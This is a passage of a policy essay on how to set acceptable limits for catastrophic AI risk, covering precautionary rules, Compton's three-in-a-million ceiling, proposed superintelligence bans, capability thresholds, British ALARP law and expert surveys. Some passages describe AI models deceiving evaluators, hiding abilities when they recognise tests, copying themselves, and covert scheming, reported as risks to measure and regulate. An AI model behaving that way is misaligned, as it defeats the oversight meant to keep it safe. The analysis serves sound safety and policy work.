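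Openness makes a limit easier to criticise, but it doesn't make the limit right. Even the lowest figure in Jones's main results, 1.9%, is 190 times HSE's yearly limit for members of the public, although his figure covers a single gamble. The gap is this large partly because these models treat humanity as one person who receives all the benefits and bears all the risk, whereas limits such as HSE's also protect people who never agreed to the danger and may gain little from it. Given the calculation's assumptions, the break-even level is the most risk a willing person should accept, but imposing a smaller risk on everyone else may still be wrong.

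## Fixed ceilings on precautionary grounds

Decision analysis needs a probability for each outcome, and nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe. A precautionary ceiling is meant to work without one, because governments base it on how grave and irreversible the harm would be. Its supporters usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Countries have written the principle into environmental agreements since the 1980s. But people use the name for at least three different rules, and only two of them can produce a ceiling.

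### Three precautionary rules

The mildest precautionary rule bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, from the UN's 1992 environment conference, applies this rule to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the delay in regulating asbestos as an example of what the rule should prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time it was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

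Under maximin, a rule from decision theory, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They can apply it without knowing any probabilities. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, and another is worth either 15 or 5. People following maximin choose the first to avoid the 5, even though they give up the chance of 15.

The strictest rule forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to carry out an activity, and not on the public. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar John Applegate describes the policy as restricting potentially dangerous activities "until the uncertainty is largely resolved".

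Suppose a regulator can't tell whether a new AI model would help terrorists make a biological weapon. Under the Rio rule, the regulator must not wait for proof before requiring safeguards, but the rule doesn't specify which ones. Under maximin, the regulator blocks the release because an engineered pandemic is worse than the loss of a useful product. Under the burden-of-proof rule, the regulator also blocks the release, but only until the company produces enough evidence of safety.

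### When each rule is defensible

Critics call the Rio rule trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the rule excludes any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A regulator breaks the rule if it refuses to act without a cost-benefit analysis and can't complete one because the probabilities are unknown.

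Maximin is harder to defend, because it can require people to give up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to special cases. In his example, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would choose B. Gardiner defends maximin under four conditions, the first three of which he adapted from John Rawls:

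- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy can afford to cut emissions. Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. Many other rules would give the same answer in such cases, so Gardiner's principle offers little guidance when precautions are expensive.

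AI may be one of the harder cases. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might produce net benefits of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban, but Sunstein would probably allow the technology because the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain. If the worst case were extinction, the same reasoning could support a ban.

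Sunstein also points out that regulators often know the range in which a probability lies. Suppose the break-even risk for an AI system is 7%, about the figure Jones calculated for unlimited wealth at a risk aversion of 2. If experts agreed that the true risk was between 10% and 40%, a regulator could reject the system without any precautionary rule. If they could narrow it only to between 0.01% and 40%, the regulator would need a reason beyond the break-even calculation to allow or forbid the system.

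In an earlier article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gave three reasons for guarding against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Only the third reason disappears as evidence improves.

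*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* draws a similar distinction between pessimism about unknown probabilities and giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Governments that impose an AI ceiling only because they don't know the risk should reconsider it once they can measure the risk. But they may have reason to keep it even then if they give catastrophe extra weight.

Defenders of the burden-of-proof rule usually want developers to meet a stated standard of evidence, not to prove safety beyond all doubt. They want this partly because a company may prefer not to look for problems if its product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise in which opponents must first offer some evidence of serious harm, and the company must then provide information about its product.

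### Compton's three in a million

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, for a 1959 article in *American Weekly*. She reported that he had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at this ceiling would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

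Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues had found convincing physical reasons why fusing nitrogen nuclei would not set off an unlimited reaction, and they considered reactions in steam from the oceans even less dangerous. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and recommended further work. But they gave no estimate of the risk, nor any results from which Compton could have calculated one.

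In 2000 Kent asked the physicist Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, about the story. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive. He said the conditions for a catastrophe could not plausibly arise, so it made no sense to give a probability. He suggested that Compton had invented the figure "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Kent infers that Compton probably did make the statement, because Compton apparently never corrected an account that made him look willing to risk humanity's future.

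Bethe criticised three in a million as an estimate of the risk, but Kent found no sign that the magazine's readers had objected to it as an acceptable ceiling. Compton seems to have chosen the ceiling himself, although he was helping to run the project it was supposed to restrain. The people at risk did not know about the ceiling, and there was no proper estimate of the risk to compare with it. Decades later, physicists again judged for themselves whether the risk from the Brookhaven collider was small enough.

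Kent wants institutions to agree on limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and to investigate well in advance whether the experiment meets them. He also wants experts with no stake in the work to take part. He doubts that everyone would accept a single number, but thinks published arguments for different numbers would help. With these steps, a ceiling would not be just one person's choice, and it would be harder to adjust when it became inconvenient. But a committee could follow them all and still have no better reason than Compton had for choosing three in a million over three in a billion.

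### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a statement against developing superintelligence. The signatories want a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports the work. A paragraph published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

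The ban would therefore apply to building such a system, even if the company never released it, but not to less capable AI tools, which the institute expects to help solve major problems. The institute's grounds for a ban range from people losing their jobs, freedom and control to national security threats and human extinction.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories as well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories. One signatory explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one many researchers requested in 2023.

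This is a burden-of-proof rule with an extra condition, since a system that scientists agreed was safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. The signatories did not specify how low the risk must be before scientists should call a system safe.

### Thresholds for intolerable AI risk

A more detailed proposal comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe intolerable risks as "absolute", because they see no benefit that could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Regulators may weigh benefits against risks only below that level. The researchers recommend thresholds in eight areas, here in shortened form:

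| Area | A model crosses the threshold if, for example |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and manuals |
| Cyberattacks | It can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | It can copy itself or substantially accelerate AI research |
| Persuasion | Its misinformation causes immediate, severe harm |
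| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxic content | It produces illegal toxic content on request |
| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Economic disruption | It displaces many workers, leaving large groups with no means to live |

The consequences of crossing a threshold would depend on the risk. For weapons, Raman and colleagues suggest that strict thresholds could halt a model's development or release. If a model might be able to deceive its evaluators, the company should stop scaling it up. For misinformation, regulators might only restrict certain uses or require more safeguards.

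They suggest numbers for a few of these tests. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, for example from 10% to 35%, or if it makes attack plans 25 points more accurate or complete. For deception, they suggest a provisional threshold of 60% accuracy at telling a test from real use, where guessing would give 50%. A model that can recognise tests might hide its abilities during them. They admit such a model could also defeat this test by answering at random.

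Raman and colleagues argue for acting early because AI could cause devastating harm and evidence about that harm is scarce. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. But a capability threshold can still leave a large risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a group attempts a biological attack, and a model raises the attempt's chance of success by 24 percentage points, just below the threshold. The model adds 0.24 percentage points, or about 1 in 400, to the yearly chance of a successful attack. That is 12 times the frequency HSE considers intolerable for an industrial accident with 50 deaths.

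### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing", because inaction, strict regulation and everything in between carry risks. A ban on superintelligence, for example, might delay cures or push development into secret programmes. Requiring proof of safety before anyone does something dangerous might therefore also prevent governments from imposing the ban.

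The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake shows how easily precautionary rules can conflict. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will work, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die either way. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing.

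Under a related rule called minimax regret, people choose the option that minimises how far they could fall short of the best available result. Doing nothing falls short by 7 if the treatment would have worked, while using the treatment falls short by 5 if it is useless, so this rule favours treatment. Which choice is "cautious" therefore depends on whether people count the benefits they might miss.

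A common reply to Sunstein is that precaution applies only when there is enough evidence of serious harm. Steel points out that this isn't sufficient, because the harm from the precaution may meet the same standard of evidence. He adds a consistency test, under which a rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and an efficiency test, under which governments should choose the least costly precaution that passes the first.

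A rule might forbid anything that credible evidence suggests could cause human extinction. Under that rule, a ban on superintelligence passes Steel's consistency test unless credible evidence suggests that the ban could also cause extinction. The ban could cause many deaths by delaying cures, but those deaths would not end humanity. If the rule instead forbade anything that could cause many deaths, it might forbid both superintelligence and the ban. The test therefore makes a ceiling on extinction risk easier to defend than one on the risk of smaller disasters. Under the efficiency test, governments should prefer strict testing to a ban if it would protect people equally well with fewer downsides.

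### Remote stories of doom

If precaution requires no probabilities, any frightening story might seem enough to trigger it. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated one version, which rules out every option with a non-zero chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Taken literally, this version would forbid ordinary air travel, since a passenger might conceivably spread a disease that killed everyone.

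According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle agree that precaution is justified only against realistic possibilities. A threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely, and the philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by asking, for instance, whether the theory behind the threat is coherent and whether anything similar has happened before.

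The fear of igniting the atmosphere fails this test if Bethe was right that the necessary conditions could not arise. Precaution then gave no reason to cancel the bomb tests, whatever number Compton had in mind. Nobody has an equally convincing argument that rules out an AI catastrophe. Sceptics may be right that some estimates of the risk are far too high, but an unlikely catastrophe can still be realistic.

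Precaution depends on a probability threshold, even when nobody states one. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a rough judgement about its probability. A regulator who takes a 1 in 100 chance of extinction seriously but ignores a 1 in a trillion chance must set the threshold somewhere between them.

### Whether a ceiling is still arbitrary

A ban on superintelligence can work for a while without a precise limit. If scientists are arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 20%, they have not agreed that the technology is safe. But suppose they later agreed that a particular system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. People would still disagree about whether that was safe, so agreement about the risk would not settle whether to lift the ban.

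Raman and colleagues' thresholds have a similar gap. Their examples of more precise thresholds use "x%" and "y%" as placeholders for numbers that regulators would have to supply. Their 25-point threshold for weapons roughly matches a warning level that the AI company Anthropic had already set for itself. In a survey they cite, 51% to 78% of experts thought third parties should set such thresholds, but an independent body would also need a reason for choosing 25 points over five.

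Precaution partly answers the objection that any AI risk limit would be arbitrary. An AI catastrophe could be irreversible, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. These reasons for caution do not depend on the limits regulators set for nuclear plants and aircraft. They support requiring developers to show that a system is safe, and stopping them until they can, but they do not determine whether "safe" means a risk below 1 in 10,000 or below 1 in a billion.

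The case for a ban also depends on what people would give up. If weaker AI tools can provide most of the benefits, as the Future of Life Institute expects, a ban on superintelligence nearly meets Gardiner's conditions. If only superintelligence could cure certain diseases, people with those diseases would lose far more by waiting, and supporters of the ban would have to explain why the danger to everyone else justifies that loss.

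## Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

A rule that stops developers until they prove a system safe needs a definition of "safe", which the precautionary principle does not provide. British safety law works without one by requiring employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

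### The Edwards case

The test comes from a lawsuit against the National Coal Board by the widow of a man named Edwards, who was killed when an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do this could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable", according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr.

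The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in all its mines would cost too much. A safety-law blog's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010) reports that the deciding point was the court's finding that only some roadways needed support. The Board had made the precaution look unaffordable by defining it too broadly. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it skipped tests on requests for help with biological weapons because it can't test a model on every possible request.

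Lord Justice Asquith set out the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the risk is so tiny by comparison that the two are in "gross disproportion". The court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner should give to money, time or trouble. Pipeline operators still quote that passage in their guidance, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

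The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever creates the risk. The Board had to show that more props were not worth their cost, and Edwards's widow did not have to prove that they were. This burden is lighter than the one in the call to prohibit superintelligence, because the owner has to prove only that nothing more was reasonably practicable, not that the mine is safe.

### The duty today

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard that regulators treat as equivalent to ALARP. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* describes these duties as applying to all employers in Great Britain and all matters of health and safety, and its description includes no exemption for companies that train AI models.

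Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use its guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last updated in October 2025. They ask an operator what more it could do to reduce a risk, and why it should not do it. For familiar hazards, the operator can usually answer both questions by referring to established good practice. ONR stresses that the law does not require good practice to match the highest standard anyone has achieved. For a novel hazard, good practice is only a starting point, and the operator must argue its case in more detail.

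The operator may include the profit it loses while installing a safety measure in the measure's cost. If the plant was going to shut for maintenance anyway, it may include only the profit lost on the extra days. It may not argue that it can't afford the measure, because ONR holds every operator to the same standard regardless of size or resources. By that rule, a small AI company would have to take the same precautions as a large one for an equally dangerous model.

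### Duty and tolerability

HSE combines the duty with its three bands of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. The top band works like an absolute limit. Below it, regulators mainly weigh costs against benefits. They look to good practice in all three bands.

HSE treats a risk in the middle band as tolerable only under certain conditions. Someone must have assessed the risk properly, using the best available evidence. The remaining risk must not be unduly high, and it must be ALARP. The company must also review the risk from time to time, in case new knowledge or techniques make further reductions practicable.

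The bands and the legal duty can lead to different conclusions about the same plant. As ONR points out, an operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still leave a risk in the top band. An operator may also break the law when its plant's risk is broadly acceptable, if it has refused a cheap improvement.

HSE favours stricter measures when a risk is uncertain, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE can assume that it does and require very strict controls. When an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks, HSE considers a ban.

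### How much disproportion is gross

Neither the courts nor the regulators have defined "gross". HSE reports that there is no authoritative guidance from judges on which factors matter, and that it has no formula of its own for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross. Its inspectors decide case by case, with the help of rules of thumb. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses the test as a ratio. A company may refuse a measure if:

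cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested the best-known factors at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones.

Suppose a chemical company can fit a valve that would prevent one expected death over the life of its plant. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so £2 million is a plausible round figure for today. The company must then fit the valve if it costs no more than:

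| Who is at risk | Factor | Highest cost the company must bear |
|---|---|---|
| The public, low risk | 2 | £4 million |
| Workers | 3 | £6 million |
| The public, higher risk | 10 | £20 million |

With a factor of ten, the company must buy the valve at £20 million but could refuse at £25 million. It could not justify that refusal by the calculation alone, because HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis undermine existing good practice.

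HSE's method of discounting also favours safety. It discounts future costs by 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits by only about 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. A death prevented 30 years from now therefore keeps about 64% of its value, instead of the 36% it would keep at the rate used for costs.

### The same calculation for extinction

Now suppose that a safeguard would cut the chance of human extinction from AI by one in a million, which prevents 8,000 expected deaths. At £2 million per death and a factor of ten, the developer must adopt it at any cost up to:

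8,000 × £2 million × 10 = £160 billion

The amount changes in proportion to the size of the cut:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Highest cost the developer must bear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | £160 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | £160 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | £160 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | £160,000 |

The required spending in the first row exceeds the world's annual output. For a cut in risk of that size, Asquith's distinction between what is reasonably practicable and what is physically possible disappears, and the developer must do everything it can. Removing the disproportion factor changes little, since a cut of one in a million would still justify spending £16 billion.

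The size of the risk reduction matters far more, and nobody can measure it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of similar valves. They have no comparable record to show whether an AI safeguard cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, a difference that changes the required spending by a factor of 1,000. A developer that wanted to avoid a £1 billion safeguard would only have to argue that it cut the risk by less than one in 160 million.

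That argument is harder to win if the developer bears the burden of proving gross disproportion, because it needs evidence that the safeguard does almost nothing and will rarely have any. But the same rule could oblige the developer to buy any expensive measure that might conceivably help, so a regulator would have to screen out fanciful proposals. ONR similarly limits the duty to "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

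Multiplying deaths by £2 million also applies a value derived from small personal risks to the loss of everyone, a mistake that a common price per life encourages. Even if the figure were right, it would limit only what the developer must spend. After spending £160 billion to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, the developer might still be imposing a 1 in 100 chance of it.

### Why the test could suit AI

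People can apply ALARP without agreeing on a limit. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept only a 1 in a billion chance can agree that a developer should spend £10 million to stop criminals stealing a dangerous model. They might agree even if they disagreed about how dangerous the model was, as long as both thought theft would make a catastrophe appreciably more likely.

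The duty also becomes stricter as safety methods improve. ONR expects operators of old nuclear plants to compare their safety measures with modern ones, and to look for a partial upgrade if a full one is impracticable. A similar rule for AI would require developers to revisit released models when someone invents a better safeguard. A fixed numerical limit gives developers that already meet it no reason to do so.

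Companies and judges also have more than 75 years of experience with the test. In Edwards, the court settled who must prove what, and later courts confirmed that a company can breach the duty by exposing people to a risk, even before anyone is harmed. This experience is an advantage over a new standard, although the courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

### "As far as possible" in the EU's AI Act

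The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used stricter wording. It would have required developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this standard was unworkable, because a developer can always add another precaution and needs to know when to stop.

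The criticism drew on medical device regulation, where the phrase "as far as possible" already had a history. The EU's device rules define the phrase to mean as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's AI proposal copied the phrase but left out the definition. In 2010 the Commission had objected to an international medical device standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. The revised standard required manufacturers to reduce risks without "room for economic considerations".

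The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients who wanted to consider costs to do it in a separate document. Manufacturers evidently kept weighing costs, but regulators and patients could no longer see how.

In practice, certifiers accept "state of the art" safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected certifiers to do the same for AI. They found the Commission's definition of "state of the art" nearly circular because it was unclear whether technical standards had to follow the state of the art or determined it. A rule that appears to ignore cost could therefore require only what the industry already does.

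The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and a requirement that someone "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this approach and suggested ALARP as a "third way". They liked ALARP's bias towards safety and the idea that the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk, which they thought suited AI's unlikely but very grave dangers. The final Act, adopted in 2024, uses the Parliament's wording on technical feasibility.

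Their argument shows that hiding the trade-off between cost and safety does not remove it. But they were mainly concerned with systems that might treat people unfairly or injure them. For such systems, a regulator can usually compare the remaining harm with the benefits. They thought ALARP could work only with political backing, and they wanted regulators to issue guidance and affected people to have a say in which risks were acceptable.

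### Complex models and safety cases

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, worked out what the duty could mean for a machine-learning model with a narrow task. Their team, which included HSE researchers, trained a model to find defects in X-ray images of welds and tested it on 246 images. Of the 169 that showed a defect, it classified nine as sound.

They then compared the model with a human inspector who charged £350 an image and who, they assumed for simplicity, never made mistakes. In a third arrangement, the inspector checked only the images in which the model had found one of the two more serious defects. This arrangement cost about £44 on average for a sound weld. For a cracked weld, it cost about £3,440, against £1,350 with the inspector alone, mainly because the model could miss the crack and the weld could then fail at great expense. If the three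 types of defect were equally common, the third arrangement was cheaper overall when at least 84.5% of the welds were sound.

The researchers also calculated when to stop testing the model. More tests are worth paying for only if they might change which arrangement the company should choose. For 100 images showing one of the serious defects, further testing was worth at most £5,107. They treated the model's risk as ALARP once tests would cost more than that.

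This stopping point is less strict than the one in Edwards, because it weighs cost and benefit equally. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to keep testing until the cost reached about £51,000. The method also depends on knowing how often the model errs and what each error costs. A developer can collect hundreds of images of cracked welds, but it has no set of past AI catastrophes to test a safeguard on.

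In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined safety cases for the most capable AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Conventional risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. They observed that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would appear to rule out releasing a model. To avoid this result, they proposed ALARP, under which a developer could release the model once further risk reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

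ALARP does not remove this difficulty, because it also weighs the harm. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability. The developer can avoid this conclusion only by giving extinction a finite value, as in the £160 billion calculation, or by making a judgement without numbers. ONR treats the test as mainly a matter of reasoned judgement, but a developer judging the risk of extinction still has to give the loss some weight.

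Feakins and colleagues make a more useful point, that developers should apply ALARP throughout a model's development. They criticise AI safety cases that rely on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed the final tests. ALARP would then cover the choice of training data and methods as well as the filters that a company adds before release. For example, removing dangerous biological information from the training data may be easy at the start but impracticable once the model exists.

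OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might misuse the idea of remaining risk by accepting the rest. Under British law, the developer could not do so merely because the improvement was large. It would have to look for the next measure and show why that one was not worth taking.

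### New technologies without adequate safeguards

ALARP requires a developer to reduce risk only as far as is reasonably practicable, which may not be enough. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found "a serious potential safety gap" in the principle as British military standards use it. A new technology may have no practicable way to reduce its risk to a level that the people affected would accept. They concluded that ALARP could be too strict or too lax for immature technologies, or both. It can be too strict because it requires further reductions even when the risk is already reasonable.

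Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and the best available safeguards would reduce that to 4%. A developer that adopts them all has met the duty if nothing else is practicable. Its defence would be as good as if the remaining risk were 0.001%, because the duty depends on whether the risk can practicably be reduced further, not on how much remains.

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, prefer to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. They draw on the record of driverless taxis in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of the cars interfering with its work. Many cars had stopped because they could not handle a situation, which made a crash less likely but sometimes blocked the way to an emergency. In another of their examples, a new system halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths,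 and some people would reject it.

The British framework closes the gap with its top band. If ONR judges the risk from an ageing plant intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running the plant, even if no further improvement is practicable, unless there is no safer alternative. An AI regulator could do the same with a system that poses a 4% risk. But it would then have to set an upper limit and justify its level, which is the problem ALARP was supposed to avoid.

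HSE's account of its own limits doesn't supply that reason. The negotiators who set those limits considered people's values and "the practicability of possible solutions". If a regulator set the AI limit partly by what developers could achieve, an industry with poor safety methods would get a looser limit.

### Industry's influence on the standard

Companies also influence what counts as practicable below the limit. ONR's recognised sources of good practice include guidance from industry bodies and an industry's long-standing unwritten customs. HSE's exposure limits for hazardous substances are another example. If scientists could not identify a safe level for a substance, a committee that included employers and employees recommended a limit based on what good workplace practice could achieve.

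In AI, a few companies may largely determine the standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted and speed up its product reviews to compete with OpenAI. They accept that Google's earlier standard may have been too strict for the public good. But Google changed it for commercial reasons, and if good practice means what leading companies do, competition between them could lower the legal standard for everyone.

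A capable regulator can resist this. ONR ranks official codes and its own guidance above industry guidance, and it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. It can also reject a practice that companies have agreed among themselves. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers working on the most advanced AI do not yet have the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. An AI regulator that adopted ALARP now would therefore depend heavily on AI companies for its idea of what was possible.

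A developer that neglects safety research may face fewer demands than one that pays for it, because a safeguard that nobody has invented is not practicable. To prevent this, a regulator could count the research itself as a precaution and require it, in addition to existing safeguards, whenever its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it might remove.

### Whether stopping counts as a measure

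A developer can always reduce the risk from a system by not building it. If the duty covers that option, ALARP may not need a separate upper limit. British rules on hazardous substances already require employers to prevent exposure where reasonably practicable, for example by not using a substance at all, before they turn to ventilation or protective equipment. ONR likewise prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it.

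Giving up one solvent is easier than giving up a whole business, but the same calculation can apply to both. Suppose an AI system would earn its developer £50 billion, and the only danger is a single chance of extinction over the system's life. With £2 million per death and a factor of ten, the developer must abandon it if the risk exceeds:

£50 billion ÷ (8 billion × £2 million × 10) = about 1 in 3.2 million

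If the system would earn £500 billion, the permitted risk rises to 1 in 320,000. The extra money does not make the people in danger any safer, and they may receive none of it.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. ONR excludes sacrifices outside the operator's own undertaking, so a developer that followed its guidance could count its lost profit but not the cures that patients would miss. The developer also could not count the danger that a rival would build the system instead, although ONR may consider risks elsewhere when it decides how to enforce the law. When HSE assesses a possible ban, it also counts losses to the public, such as convenience and choice. If a regulator did the same for AI and valued the lost benefits at £10 trillion, the permitted risk would rise to about 1 in 16,000.

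These figures are break-even risks, like those from decision analysis, except that each expected death counts ten times. They depend on the same disputed judgements about how valuable AI's benefits are and how bad extinction would be. A regulator has to defend those judgements if it treats stopping as a way to reduce risk. Otherwise, it has to defend an upper limit or let the developer run any risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

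## Letting the public set the limit

Any upper limit on AI risk depends on value judgements, such as how much a cure for cancer is worth and how much worse extinction is than the deaths of most people. If these questions have no correct answer until somebody chooses one, the people who bear the risk seem to have the best claim to choose. If they or their representatives settled on a limit of 1 in a million, that choice would give people a reason to respect it instead of 1 in 2 million, just as a speed limit gives drivers a reason to keep to 30 miles an hour.

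Companies currently choose the limit for the public. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set a limit, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, because society has not agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk, developers can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify.

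A public decision doesn't mean everyone has consented. If 60% of voters accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of extinction, the other 40% would face it too, and they could object to the majority's decision as strongly as they could to a company's. A vote has more authority within the range that existing limits leave open, such as the gap between HSE's upper and lower figures for risk to the public.

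### What experts prefer

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set limits and on what grounds. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI. The rest were AI researchers from outside the network. In September and October 2024, 166 experts took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 130 people answered these two:

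| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| What should a risk limit be based on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
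| | Risks people accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |

The experts clearly rejected limits that companies set alone and, less strongly, limits that governments set alone. This result is compatible with Koessler and colleagues' view, since a regulator could take advice from a panel and still make the final decision.

The experts agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42), but they gave no basis for a risk limit more than mild support. The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, and support for expert opinion is unsurprising from a group of experts. They also tended to agree that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so even those who supported borrowing them may have seen them only as a starting point.

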